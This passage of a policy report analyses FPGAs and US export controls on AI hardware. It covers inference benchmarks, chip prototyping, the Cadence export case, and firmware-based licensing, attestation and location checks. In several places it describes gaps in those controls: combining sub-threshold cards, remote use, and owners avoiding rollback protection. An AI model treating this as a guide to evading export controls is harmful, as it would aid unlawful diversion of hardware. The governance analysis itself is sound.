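| Zhang and colleagues | Alveo U280 | Llama 3.2 1B, mostly four-bit | A100, 16-bit | FPGA decodes 1.6 times as fast, 3.1 times the tokens per joule |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alveo V80, projected | Llama 3.2 1B, mostly four-bit | A100, 16-bit | FPGA decodes 6.6 times as fast, 4.1 times the tokens per joule |
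| Yang and colleagues | Alveo U55C | models of 1 to 20 billion weights, partly MXFP4 | A40, same weights | GPU 2.7 times as fast on short texts but uses 1.75 times the energy |
| *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) | Alveo U50C | small special-purpose model | RTX 5090, 32-bit | FPGA 1.3 times as fast after a 32-token prompt, half as fast after 256 tokens |

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared a four-bit FPGA design with a 16-bit GPU, which reads nearly four times as many bytes for each token. When they gave the A100 GPU four-bit weights too, the V80 FPGA outperformed it only on long answers. The V80 figures are also projections from measurements on the U280. Compression raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.9 to 12.7.

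Yang and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because both devices read the same weights in the same format. The A40 GPU was faster in every test, by an average factor of 4.2 on texts of 16,000 tokens. It drew 4.7 times as much power as the FPGA card on average, but on long texts it used only 1.18 times as much energy per token. Both devices are several years old, and the power figures exclude the host computers.

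With the special-purpose model, an FPGA quickly loses its speed lead as the prompt gets longer. With a 32-token prompt, the U50C FPGA produced 518 tokens per second over the whole request, against 407 for the RTX 5090. With 256 tokens, the FPGA fell to 187 while the GPU stayed at 404, though the GPU still used 2.8 times as much energy as the FPGA.

### Positron's claims

Positron, an American company founded in 2023, has sold a server called Atlas that contains eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* claims that Atlas generates 151.9 tokens per second for each of eight simultaneous users of Llama 2 70B, compared with 46.8 for Nvidia's DGX H100 server. It lists Atlas at $175,000 and 1,800 watts, and the DGX H100 at $309,000 and 3,800 watts.

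The first figure doesn't show how Positron reduced its need for memory bandwidth. At 16 bits, the model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and reading them 151.9 times per second would require about 21 terabytes per second. Eight Agilex 7 FPGAs with the fastest memory Altera offers provide about 8 terabytes per second. Positron must therefore have compressed the weights to about six bits or fewer, or used a technique that produces several tokens from one pass through the weights. The comparison is fair only if the Nvidia server used the same compression or technique.

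Other claims are also difficult to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* reports 280 tokens per second per user on Llama 3.1 8B for a 2,000-watt Atlas, while *Powerful AI Inference*, from the hardware's reseller BittWare, reports almost the same speed from two cards in a demonstration. With 16-bit weights, 280 tokens per second needs 4.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which Atlas's eight cards could supply but two could not. None of these figures comes from an independent test. The claim most consistent with the academic work is in VentureBeat's *Positron believes it has found the secret to take on Nvidia*, which reports that Atlas uses 93 per cent of its memory bandwidth, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for typical GPUs.

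A second company, ElastixAI, builds language-model inference on FPGAs. Its founder, Rastegari, told All About Circuits that a custom chip takes more than three years to reach production, while needs can change within months. When he joined Meta, 20 tokens per second was enough for a voice assistant, but models that reason at length before answering now need about 200.

### Servers full of chips below the threshold

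Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a chip meeting the limits in 3A090. The test applies to each chip separately, so the scores of the chips in a machine are not added together. Eight Stratix 10 NX FPGAs have a combined TPP of 9,152, nearly twice the 4,800 threshold for a single chip, but 4A090 would not cover a server containing them. The performance density test does not apply to them either, because it starts at a TPP of 1,600 per chip.

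Older rules do add up the performance of multiple processors, but they measure it in high-precision arithmetic. Entry 4A003 covers computers based on their speed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which AI inference hardly uses. BIS also restricts exports for supercomputers in China, which it defines as installations capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second. A cluster of FPGAs that serves language models in four-bit arithmetic could stay well below both rules' thresholds.

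Splitting a model across several FPGAs works well for text generation. Each card holds part of every layer and reads only its own weights, so eight cards have eight times the memory bandwidth of one. The cards must exchange partial results, which for Llama 3.1 8B are lists of 4,096 numbers. Each card sends roughly half a megabyte per token, while the cards together read 8 gigabytes of weights. Each exchange takes a few microseconds, which limits the gain from adding more cards. DFX, a research system of four U280 cards, reached about 120 tokens per second on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2.

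How many FPGAs it takes to match a GPU depends on what the buyer needs. Zhang and colleagues list the V80 at 820 gigabytes per second, 190 watts and a peak of 58 trillion operations per second. They label the last figure as 32-bit arithmetic, but it matches the 8-bit peak of the card's DSP blocks, which would give a TPP of about 464. AMD launched the card at $9,495. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists AMD's MI300X, a GPU from 2023, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 5.3 terabytes per second and 750 watts. Nvidia's current Rubin has a TPP of about 140,000 and, according to Nvidia, a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second.

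| To match | V80 cards | Rated power of the cards | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X memory bandwidth | 7 | 1.3 kW | $66,000 |
| MI300X arithmetic | 45 | 8.6 kW | $430,000 |
| Rubin memory bandwidth | 27 | 5.1 kW | $260,000 |
| Rubin arithmetic | 300 | 57 kW | $2.8 million |

These estimates leave out servers, networking and the efficiency lost by dividing the work among cards, so the real costs would be higher. Building multipliers from lookup tables could reduce the number of cards needed for arithmetic, though probably by no more than about half. Matching a Rubin's arithmetic takes about eleven times as many cards as matching its bandwidth, so a threshold based on arithmetic makes FPGAs look much weaker than they are at generating text for a few users.

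BIS could close the gap by adding up the TPP of every chip in a server. About ten V80 cards would then reach 4,800, but a buyer could order the cards separately and install them after delivery. Mast has proposed a limit on memory bandwidth, which would restrict the relevant quantity more directly, but it applies to single chips and is set well above the V80's bandwidth.

### Training on FPGAs

FPGAs are much less suited to training than to inference. Training processes many tokens together, so arithmetic usually limits its speed, and it changes the weights at every step, which rules out circuits or tables built around fixed weights. A common training method also needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, while a V80 has 32 gigabytes.

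By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A thousand V80 cards would need about five months at their peak eight-bit rate, which no system sustains. A thousand MI300X GPUs would need about six days at their peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. FPGAs' low TPP scores therefore reasonably reflect their value for training.

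There is little research on training with FPGAs. Blankestijn, Odyurt and Yousefzadeh (2026), in *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms*, collected 108 papers from 2024 and early 2025 on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They excluded only 12 for having a title or abstract that indicated a focus on training. No developer is publicly known to have trained a large language model on FPGAs.

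### Whether FPGAs matter enough to regulate

The case for leaving FPGAs out of a mandate is mostly economic. Cloud companies serve many users together, which favours chips that can do a lot of arithmetic, and the largest models need an impractical number of FPGA cards. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1.5 terabytes in MXFP4. The weights alone would fill 47 V80 cards, compared with eight MI300X GPUs. The companies that know FPGA inference best have also moved towards fixed chips. Microsoft now designs its own Maia AI processors, and Positron plans to build its next system around a custom chip.

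A GPU's lower cost is irrelevant to a buyer who cannot get one. Effective controls would leave such buyers comparing FPGAs with whatever else they could obtain, and Chinese researchers have the skills to use FPGAs. FlightLLM came from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Infinigence-AI, a Chinese start-up. Text generation is also a growing part of inference. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) finds that it accounts for most of the delay in current models, because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

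A buyer with a few GPUs could also add FPGAs to serve more users. *HyCoInfer* proposes using GPUs to process the prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and FPGAs to generate the answers, which needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Such a system would need fewer export-controlled chips to serve the same number of users.

Still, the evidence that GPU controls have raised demand for FPGAs is thin. Dai and colleagues give energy and delay as their reasons for using FPGAs and do not mention export rules, and teams in South Korea and the United States publish similar designs. Chinese buyers can also use older GPUs, rented GPUs abroad or domestic AI processors such as Huawei's, all of which need less engineering. They would also need a large number of FPGAs. Matching the memory bandwidth of 1,000 Rubin GPUs would take about 27,000 V80 cards, costing some $255 million, or about 7 per cent of the annual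 sales of AMD's embedded division. AMD and its distributors would probably notice an order of that size.

A location mandate would shift less demand to FPGAs than an export ban would. A lawful buyer can still get a GPU with location verification and loses little from the verification, so only someone who meant to divert the chip would have a reason to choose an FPGA instead. That person might want a few dozen cards to run a medium-sized model privately, which FPGAs can do today.

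## How FPGAs are used to prototype AI chips

Designers can load a new AI chip's circuits into a group of FPGAs and run them as working hardware months before a factory makes the first sample. This is called prototyping, and it could help a company that cannot buy Nvidia's GPUs design a replacement.

Designers prototype chips because mistakes are expensive. For a large chip on an advanced process, the masks (the patterned plates used to print the circuits) can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a foundry takes months to deliver the first chips. A logic error found after that may require new masks and another wait. Programmers also need hardware to test drivers and compilers on before the chip arrives, or it will have no software to run. AMD (2023) argues that AI workloads have made new chips more complex, and All About Circuits cites another cause, the growing practice of building one product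 from several dies.

### From a design to a running prototype

Engineers start with the new chip's design in a hardware description language, which is also how FPGA designs are written. Some parts, such as the chip's memory blocks, clock network and analogue circuits, do not carry over, so engineers substitute what the FPGA offers. They often shrink the design too. An AI chip may contain a hundred identical cores, but a prototype with two will expose most logic errors.

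Partitioning software then divides the design among several FPGAs. Signals that ran inside one chip now have to cross between devices, and there are usually far more of them than pins, so many signals take turns on each wire. Suppose 40,000 signals cross between two FPGAs joined by 1,000 wires. Each wire carries 40 signals in turn. If it can carry a billion bits per second, it updates each signal 25 million times a second, and the design cannot run faster than 25 MHz. With *S* signals, *P* wires and *r* bits per second on each wire, the highest clock speed is

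*f* = *Pr* / *S*

Doubling the number of pins allows twice the speed. A larger FPGA also helps, because the design can be split into fewer pieces, with fewer signals passing between them. AMD cites this as an advantage of its largest device, the VP1902, and claims twice the system speed of the previous generation.

The design tools place and route each FPGA's share of the chip design separately, which can take many hours. Engineers then load all the configuration files, start the clocks together and run real software, from an operating system to a small neural network. Siemens sells a prototyping machine called Veloce proFPGA CS. In AMD's case study, a Siemens manager recommends it for checking chips and software together before manufacture.

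When a prototype produces a wrong result, engineers can trace the error by adding probes, small circuits in the FPGA fabric that record chosen signals. According to Altera, one commercial system supports up to 32,000 probes per FPGA. Some large FPGAs also let engineers read and overwrite the contents of the flip-flops, so they can restart the design from a chosen state. Intel offered this on only one member of its Stratix 10 family, the GX 10M, which it built for prototyping. Once engineers find the error, they correct the hardware description and compile it again. A prototype tests the chip's logic, but it cannot show how fast the finished chip will run or how much power it will draw.

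### Simulation, emulation and prototyping

Designers have two other ways to test a chip before manufacture. A simulator is a program that calculates the chip's behavior on ordinary computers. It shows every signal but is extremely slow on a large design. An emulator is a cabinet of special-purpose chips that imitates the design in hardware. It compiles a design faster than FPGA tools do and shows more of its signals, but it runs more slowly than an FPGA prototype and can cost millions of dollars.

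The speeds below are roughly typical for a large chip, but individual designs can be ten times faster or slower. Starting an operating system might take 10 billion clock cycles.

| Method | Typical speed | Typical capacity | Time for 10 billion cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 Hz | limited by the computer's memory | 3 years |
| Emulation | 1 MHz | up to tens of billions of gates | 2.8 hours |
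| FPGA prototype | 20 MHz | about 50 to 100 million gates per large FPGA | 8 minutes |
| Finished chip | 2 GHz | the whole design | 5 seconds |

(A gate here is a simple logic function of about four transistors.)

Emulators and prototypes overlap. Cadence designs its own processors for its Palladium emulators, while Synopsys builds its ZeBu emulators from FPGAs. Those two companies and Siemens are the largest suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA), the software and equipment for designing chips, and AMD named all three as collaborators on the VP1902. A control on large FPGAs would therefore affect all three companies but would not cover Palladium.

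### The largest devices

Xilinx had sold FPGAs for chip prototyping since its 28-nanometre generation, according to AIwire's *Xilinx Announces General Availability of VU19P, World's Largest FPGA* (2020). Xilinx (2019) announced the VU19P with 9 million logic cells. Intel, which then owned Altera, followed within months with the GX 10M. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Launches Stratix 10 GX 10M; 10M LEs, Two Massive Interconnected Dies* describes that chip as aimed mainly at prototyping and emulation. AMD's VP1902, the newest of the three, has four dies of programmable logic, according to AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC*. The table compares them with two FPGAs built for more general use. Makers count logic cells differently, so comparisons between brands are approximate.

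| Device | Logic cells (millions) | User pins | Transceivers | DSP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VP1902 | 18.5 | 2,328 | 160 | 6,864 |
| Altera Stratix 10 GX 10M | 10.2 | 2,304 | 48 | 3,456 |
| AMD VU19P | 9.0 | over 2,000 | 80 | 3,840 |
| AMD VU13P (general use) | 3.8 | 832 | 128 | 12,288 |
| Altera Stratix 10 GX 2800 (general use) | 2.8 | 1,160 | 96 | 5,760 |

Makers of prototyping boards convert logic cell counts into gate counts. proFPGA's *UltraScale+ VU19P Prototyping Board* offers up to 48 million gates on one VU19P, and S2C's *S10 GX 10M Prodigy Logic System* offers about 56 million on one GX 10M. Both figures equal a little over five gates per logic cell, which suggests that a VP1902 would provide about 100 million gates.

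Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If half of them are in logic, the chip has about 10 billion gates, and a complete prototype would need around 100 VP1902s. But the H100's die has 144 nearly identical cores, and one core would have fewer than 70 million gates, which might just fit on a single device. A design team could therefore do useful work with a few FPGAs. AMD and its distributors would be much less likely to notice an order of that size than one for the thousands of cards needed to replace GPUs in inference.

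### Why TPP ranks these devices wrongly

A prototype running at 20 MHz does very little arithmetic, so peak performance hardly matters. The designer needs room for the circuits and enough connections to join the pieces. Makers of prototyping devices leave out DSP blocks to make space for logic. The GX 10M has 3.7 times as many logic cells as the GX 2800 but only 60 per cent of its DSP blocks. The VU19P holds more than twice as much logic as the VU13P, but its TPP, counting only fixed multipliers, is at most about 185, less than a third of the VU13P's 591.

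If BIS also counted the multipliers that could be built in the fabric, the VP1902 would score about 2,560 at eight bits, assuming the VC1902's rates. That would put it in the lighter tier of 3A090 if its total die area were under 1,600 mm² and BIS considered it a data-centre chip. AMD's product brief lists data centres among the chip's target applications. The VP1902 could therefore come under a mandate because of multipliers that hardly any buyer would build.

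The older limits on pins and transceivers are a better fit because they measure the connections that determine a prototype's speed. All three prototyping devices have about three times the 700 pins that trigger control. Even the GX 10M, with the slowest transceivers, reaches 835 gigabits per second (48 × 17.4), above the limit of 500. But both general-use FPGAs in the table exceed these limits too. A limit of 2,000 pins would separate the two groups, and a minimum number of logic cells would measure capacity directly. Buyers could respond by joining more of the smaller devices. S2C still lists the GX 2800 and the VU13P for prototyping, though a design split across more devices would usually run more slowly.

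### Who uses them

American AI chip developers are open about their prototyping. Nvidia uses Cadence's emulators and FPGA prototyping machines to develop its GPUs, and has publicly endorsed them. Designers don't need to own FPGAs to prototype on them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested an open-source AI accelerator called Gemmini on Xilinx FPGAs rented through Amazon's cloud.

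There is less evidence about China. S2C, based in Shanghai, sells prototyping systems built on AMD and Altera FPGAs, and AMD promotes it as a partner. Chinese chip designers can therefore get American devices from a local supplier. Some of these designers probably work on AI chips, but no public record shows a named Chinese AI chip developer using American FPGAs to prototype its chips.

The closest documented case involves supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied Central South CAD Center, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had placed on its Entity List in 2015. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists ten sales of EDA hardware worth about $22 million between 2016 and 2020, and loans of hardware and related software worth another $9.9 million. DLA Piper (2025) describes the loaned equipment as emulation hardware,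 but BIS does not say whether any of it contained FPGAs. Cadence's sales team had planned to support the customer on a "7nm project". When the loans were due to end in 2020, a sales director warned colleagues that the machines were fully occupied and the project could not be delayed any further. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in all, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

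### Export measures on design tools

BIS classified Cadence's hardware under 3B991, a code it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Cadence needed licences because of who the customer was, and an ordinary Chinese company could have bought the same machines without a licence. Large FPGAs sold as separate chips do need a licence for China. If BIS classifies FPGA-based machines the same way as Cadence's, a Chinese designer may be able to buy a machine containing these FPGAs without a licence.

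BIS has acted more often on design software. In August 2022 it imposed controls on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced processes. In May 2025 it went much further and sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) reports that Cadence's letter required a licence to supply its main classes of design software and technology to anyone in China. Software already installed there could keep running, but the companies could not update it. The law firm's account does not mention the hardware code.

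The letters were in force for less than six weeks. Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that BIS had lifted its restrictions on the company, effective immediately, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported the same for Cadence and Siemens. BIS has not confirmed any replacement.

BIS's latest measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to manufacturing and has been in force since 19 November. It leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for them abroad is not a controlled AI chip. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to deliver such a chip unless they can overcome the presumption that it is controlled. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone processors, while they applied for licences, according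 to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### Location checks and end-use licences

A location check on a prototyping FPGA could reveal that someone had moved it from Singapore to Shenzhen. It would have helped little in the Cadence case, because Cadence knew the equipment was in Changsha and the deception concerned the customer's identity. Cadence's database listed a street address that does not exist but closely resembles one on the university's campus, and a signal-based check is far too coarse to tell the two apart. The check might not have worked at all, since a technician reported that the site had no internet access.

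A designer can also use a prototype remotely from another country. An engineer in Shanghai could send configuration files to a machine in a permitted location and read back the results, and the machine would pass every location check. The November rule restricts remote access to AI chips, but only in data centres that provide such customers with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if each VP1902 counted as 2,560 TPP, it would take about 4,700 of them to reach that threshold, many times what a prototype needs.

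Usage limits have a different weakness. A few FPGAs running slowly can stay under a cap on computation or on the number of linked chips and still validate a design that a foundry then manufactures by the hundred thousand. Such caps make sense for training, where more computation produces a more capable model. In prototyping, the harm comes from the manufactured chips, which are made after the FPGAs have been used.

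End-use licensing requires the exporter to establish who the buyer is and what it is designing, and BIS can refuse a license, attach conditions or stop later shipments. This addresses the purpose of the work, which checking a chip's location cannot reveal, but it depends heavily on honest answers. Cadence asked its customer for a written assurance about end use in January 2019. It kept selling until September 2020, although its own technicians were visiting a military campus and some of its sales staff knew whom they were supplying.

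The same case shows why licensing may work better for complete machines than for loose FPGAs. Emulators need installation, repairs and software from the maker, so the maker has repeated chances to notice a problem and can withdraw support. Cadence's software also needs licence keys. Huawei and two other companies downloaded Cadence software after BIS had added them to the Entity List, but without keys they could not use most of it. A buyer of loose FPGAs needs much less from the seller, and a small order gives a distributor little reason to ask questions.

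Foundry controls target the harm more directly than either approach because they apply to the AI chip itself, but they are weakest when the foundry is Chinese. SMIC, China's largest foundry, already makes AI processors for Huawei, and American rules constrain it far less than they constrain TSMC or Samsung. For designs that SMIC will manufacture, prototyping is one of the few stages that still involve American suppliers. Withholding prototyping equipment would probably delay such a design rather than stop it, since the designer could fall back on simulation, older FPGAs or machines already in China. BIS could start by requiring a licence for large emulation and prototyping machines bound for China, as it does for the largest FPGAs sold separately. Many Chinese customers design phone and car chips, so BIS would have to review many harmless sales to find the few AI projects.

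## Which governance functions an FPGA's fixed circuits can carry

The buyer of an FPGA decides what its fabric does, but the configuration controller must first load the buyer's circuits. On recent devices, this controller can check signatures, store secrets and reject a configuration file. Any mandate that relies on the chip itself, rather than on audits and company statements, would have to use this controller. AMD's and Altera's controllers have much the same circuits but differ in who signs the software that runs on them, which matters more for governance.

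### From power-on to a working chip

On an AMD Versal, the controller's boot code is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. According to AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Technical Reference Manual* (2026), fixed logic first puts the test ports into a safe state and clears the controller's registers. It then computes a hash of the boot code, a short number that changes if any bit of the code changes, and compares it with a reference hash stored in the chip. If the two match, a small processor starts to run the code. If they differ, the chip by default records the error and carries on. The buyer can make it lock down instead by programming fuses, which are bits that can be changed only once.

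The boot code fetches a larger program, the loader, from outside the chip. A buyer who wants protection signs the loader with a private key and burns a hash of the matching public key into the fuses. The boot code then checks the public key against the hash and the signature against the key, and decrypts the loader if it is encrypted. The fuses have room for three hashes, and programming any one makes the chip require signatures on all software it loads, according to AMD's *Versal ACAP System Software Developers Guide* (2021). AMD also offers an encryption-only mode, which works because only someone with the chip's secret key can produce a file that decrypts correctly. A chip with blank fuses accepts a loader from anyone, but once set to either mode it cannot return to unprotected start-up.

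The loader sets up the fixed parts of the chip, including the clocks, memory controllers and transceivers, as AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC System Software Developers Guide* (2023) describes. It also configures the fabric and keeps running afterwards to handle errors and to reload parts of the fabric on request.

The Secure Device Manager, a controller in Altera's Agilex 7, contains boot code in read-only memory, cryptographic circuits, sensors, and three processors that run the same instructions in step so that a fault in one shows up (Altera, *Agilex 7 Configuration User Guide*, 2025). The boot code loads firmware that Altera has written and signed, and Intel's design guidelines for the chip state that the signature check always takes place. Altera's design software puts a copy of this firmware into every configuration file (Altera, *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices*, 2025), and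 the chip does not store it permanently. The firmware checks the buyer's part of the file for corruption, verifies the buyer's signature if the fuses hold a key for it, decrypts the design and loads it into the fabric.

Both makers can protect the decryption key with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between transistors. Each chip produces its own value, which even the manufacturer cannot duplicate in another chip. The chip regenerates this value when needed and uses it to decrypt the stored key, so someone who reads the stored data gets only an encrypted key. Altera also uses the function to prove that a chip is genuine.

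### Who holds the keys

Today the buyer usually holds the keys and uses them to protect its own work, for example to stop a competitor from copying a radar design from the memory chip on the circuit board. AMD's software computes the hash for the fuses from the customer's own key files. Altera says the key in an Agilex's fuses "identifies the device owner", and the owner may leave it out.

Altera nevertheless holds one key that every Agilex depends on, the firmware key. If Altera added a licence check to that firmware, a customer could not remove it. AMD has no equivalent hold over a Versal with blank fuses. It publishes the loader's source code, which OpenEmbedded's *plm-firmware* lists under the permissive MIT licence, and AMD's *PLM Software* shows where customers can insert their own code. A customer who found a licence check in the loader could delete it and compile the rest.

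AMD could close this gap by burning its own key into each chip at the factory. Because any of the three key slots can be used, AMD would also have to disable the other two. Otherwise, a buyer could put a key in one of them and sign an altered loader. According to the 2020 edition of AMD's guide, the key holder can revoke two of the three keys, but revoking the last one leaves the chip unable to start. AMD would then hold the only working key to every chip. If that key leaked, AMD could not replace it on chips already sold, and anyone able to revoke it could permanently disable a chip.

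AMD would not have to sign every customer's design under this arrangement. Versal uses a primary key to authorize secondary keys, which sign the files. AMD could sign the loader and authorize a secondary key for the customer to sign everything else. This works only if the boot code rejects a loader signed with the customer's key. A regulator in AMD's position could withhold approval from particular customers or, if it also inspected designs, from particular configuration files.

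Whoever signs the controller's firmware could in principle write a version that leaks a customer's design, because the firmware handles the design after decryption. The signing key alone does not let anyone read the design, which is encrypted with a separate key. Altera's customers already trust Altera not to leak their designs, but many of them, especially defence companies outside the United States, would be less willing to trust a government.

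### Identity and attestation

For attestation, the controller needs a random number from the verifier, a secret key that only this chip holds, and a hash of what it has loaded. According to Altera, an Agilex sends the verifier a certificate of its identity and a signed measurement of its configuration file. The verifier checks the certificate against a list of genuine chips, and the measurement against a reference value that the design software produced when compiling the file. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old response.

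The identity check works whatever design the buyer has loaded into the fabric, because the controller answers it. It would support the audits and company statements that the Chip Security Act would accept, and it is harder to forge than a serial number printed on the package. The measurement is less useful to a regulator. It can show that a chip is running the same design as last month, or a design the verifier already has on file. If the hash matches nothing on file, the verifier learns only that the design is unfamiliar. Altera built the feature for FPGA operators, who have the reference values because they compiled or bought the designs. A regulator would have to collect these values from every owner, and a design on file might still contain a processor that runs any model.

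A Versal has circuits that compute hashes and check signatures, which its loader could use for attestation. However, a buyer who can rewrite the loader could make it sign a false statement. To prevent this, AMD would need to reserve a signing key for code that the buyer cannot replace.

### Location verification

A location check needs the same secret key and a server that measures how long the signed reply takes. The controller can sign the reply but has no network connection of its own on either chip. An Agilex controller accepts commands through the test port, the built-in Arm processor or the fabric. On a server card, the server's challenge would typically reach the host computer first, then cross a link that passes through circuits the buyer has configured.

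A buyer can therefore block the chip's signed reply by leaving out the connecting circuit, but cannot forge it. The rule would have to treat a missing reply as a failed check, so some honest owners with unusual designs would fail. A card maker could avoid this by connecting the test port to the card's management controller, a small separate processor that monitors power and temperature.

Signing time also affects how closely the server can limit the chip's distance. Suppose the server is 300 kilometres away along the fibre and the controller takes 5 milliseconds to sign. The signal's round trip takes 3 milliseconds, so the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 800 kilometres. If the maker guarantees that no chip signs in less than 4.5 milliseconds, the server can subtract that time and lower the limit to 350 kilometres. A maker can guarantee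 this for a fixed circuit running its own firmware, but not for a signing circuit that the buyer built in the fabric, because a better design might be faster.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that location checks could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips, and so spare some countries from wider export controls. Altera could add such a check to new designs through an ordinary software release, which fits the limit on hardware changes in the June amendment to the Chip Security Act. AMD could write the check just as easily, but would first have to make the key inaccessible to the buyer.

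### Offline licensing

The most detailed published design for offline licensing comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, and is meant for AI chips already on the market. A licence is a small file that states how many clock cycles it permits, which chip it is for and its own serial number, with a regulator's signature. Applied to an FPGA, the design would work as follows:

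1. At power-on, the controller looks for a stored licence before it loads the buyer's design.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the identity of the chip, and whether the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If a check fails, it reports an error and leaves the fabric blank.
4. If the licence is valid, it records the serial number permanently, loads the design and starts to count down the allowance.
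5. When the allowance reaches zero, it looks for another licence and, if there is none, stops the chip.

Both controllers can already carry out the refusal. A Versal in lockdown clears user data and keys from its volatile memory. Altera offers a decommissioning function that erases a chip's secrets and prevents anyone from configuring it again, which is far more drastic than making the chip wait for a new licence.

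The countdown needs to change for FPGAs because the buyer chooses the clock speeds of the fabric. Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the A40 GPU runs at 1,740 MHz and the FPGA design at 185 MHz. Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles would last about a week on that GPU and two months on that FPGA. If the controller counted cycles of its own clock instead, every buyer would get the same running time, and the countdown would not depend on the configuration.

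Petrie rates three hardware features as essential: verified firmware, protection against rollback to older firmware, and non-volatile memory that the owner cannot alter. The memory records used licences and holds the chip's identity. Attestation, duplicate usage meters and tamper protection are desirable extras. Nvidia's public description of its H100 GPU led Petrie to conclude that it already has all the essential features. The two FPGA families compare with the list as follows:

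| Feature | Altera Agilex 7 | AMD Versal |
|---|---|---|
| Verified firmware | yes, Altera signs it and the chip always checks | fixed boot code, but the buyer can supply and sign the loader |
| Rollback protection | one-way version counters, which the owner controls | revocation of up to 255 secondary keys, which the owner controls |
| Secure non-volatile memory | fuses, including a counter that goes up to 495 | fuses, including 256 revocation bits |
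| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | partly, the licence record would be new | only with a signing key that the buyer cannot use |
| Tamper protection | sensors and automatic responses | voltage and temperature monitoring, if the buyer enables it |

The Agilex nearly meets the list, but its rollback protection is under the owner's control. Intel (2023) describes how an owner can add its own signature and version number to Altera's firmware, then raise a counter so that the chip rejects older versions. An owner who wanted to avoid licensing would leave the counter unchanged and keep using an old configuration file, which contains the old firmware. To prevent this, Altera would have to control a counter itself and raise it before selling the chip, as Petrie recommends for AI chips in general. On a Versal, the equivalent step is to revoke the key that signed the old loader, which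 helps a regulator only if someone other than the buyer holds the primary key.

Fuses also limit the number of licences. Intel's *Programming Counter Fuses* describes four version counters on the Agilex 7 that go up to 63 and a time-stamp counter that goes up to 495. If Altera could spare the time-stamp counter and each licence advanced it by one, weekly licences would last nine and a half years. But in Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power. A machine switched off every night would need a new licence every morning and would exhaust the counter in 16 months. That hardly matters in a data centre, where cards run continuously, but it would rule out the design for much embedded equipment.

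Petrie offers a fallback for chips without secure memory. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs the request and sends it back. This saves fuses but needs some contact with the regulator at every start.

Estimates of how soon licensing could be ready vary widely. Petrie thinks a robust firmware version could take about six months to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years to spread. Much of the gap arises because Petrie's licence limits running time, whereas the meters Ansari assesses would count arithmetic operations. An FPGA controller can keep time, but it has no general way to count operations in the fabric.

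Researchers have found flaws in the configuration protection of some FPGA families, and the makers cannot repair some of these flaws after sale. Petrie accepts that expensive physical attacks may succeed on single chips and aims mainly to stop attacks that work cheaply on thousands. That standard suits large AI training clusters but is weaker for prototyping, where a design team may need only a few FPGAs and can afford to spend heavily on attacking each one.

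### Limits on speed and bandwidth

To limit speed, the controller would compare the settings in the buyer's file with a ceiling from the maker or regulator. It would lower or reject any setting above the ceiling as it sets up each clock, memory controller and transceiver. A Versal's loader already writes these settings, so the function would add little work, but the limit would again hold only if the buyer cannot replace the loader.

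Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested such limits on a simulated Nvidia A100 GPU running the main calculations of language models. Their preferred controls act on the memory system and need fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops. Reducing the GPU's shared cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of prompt reading by up to 80 per cent but barely affected text generation. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed text generation. Running the external memory's clock at an eighth of its normal rate slowed text generation by 68 per cent.

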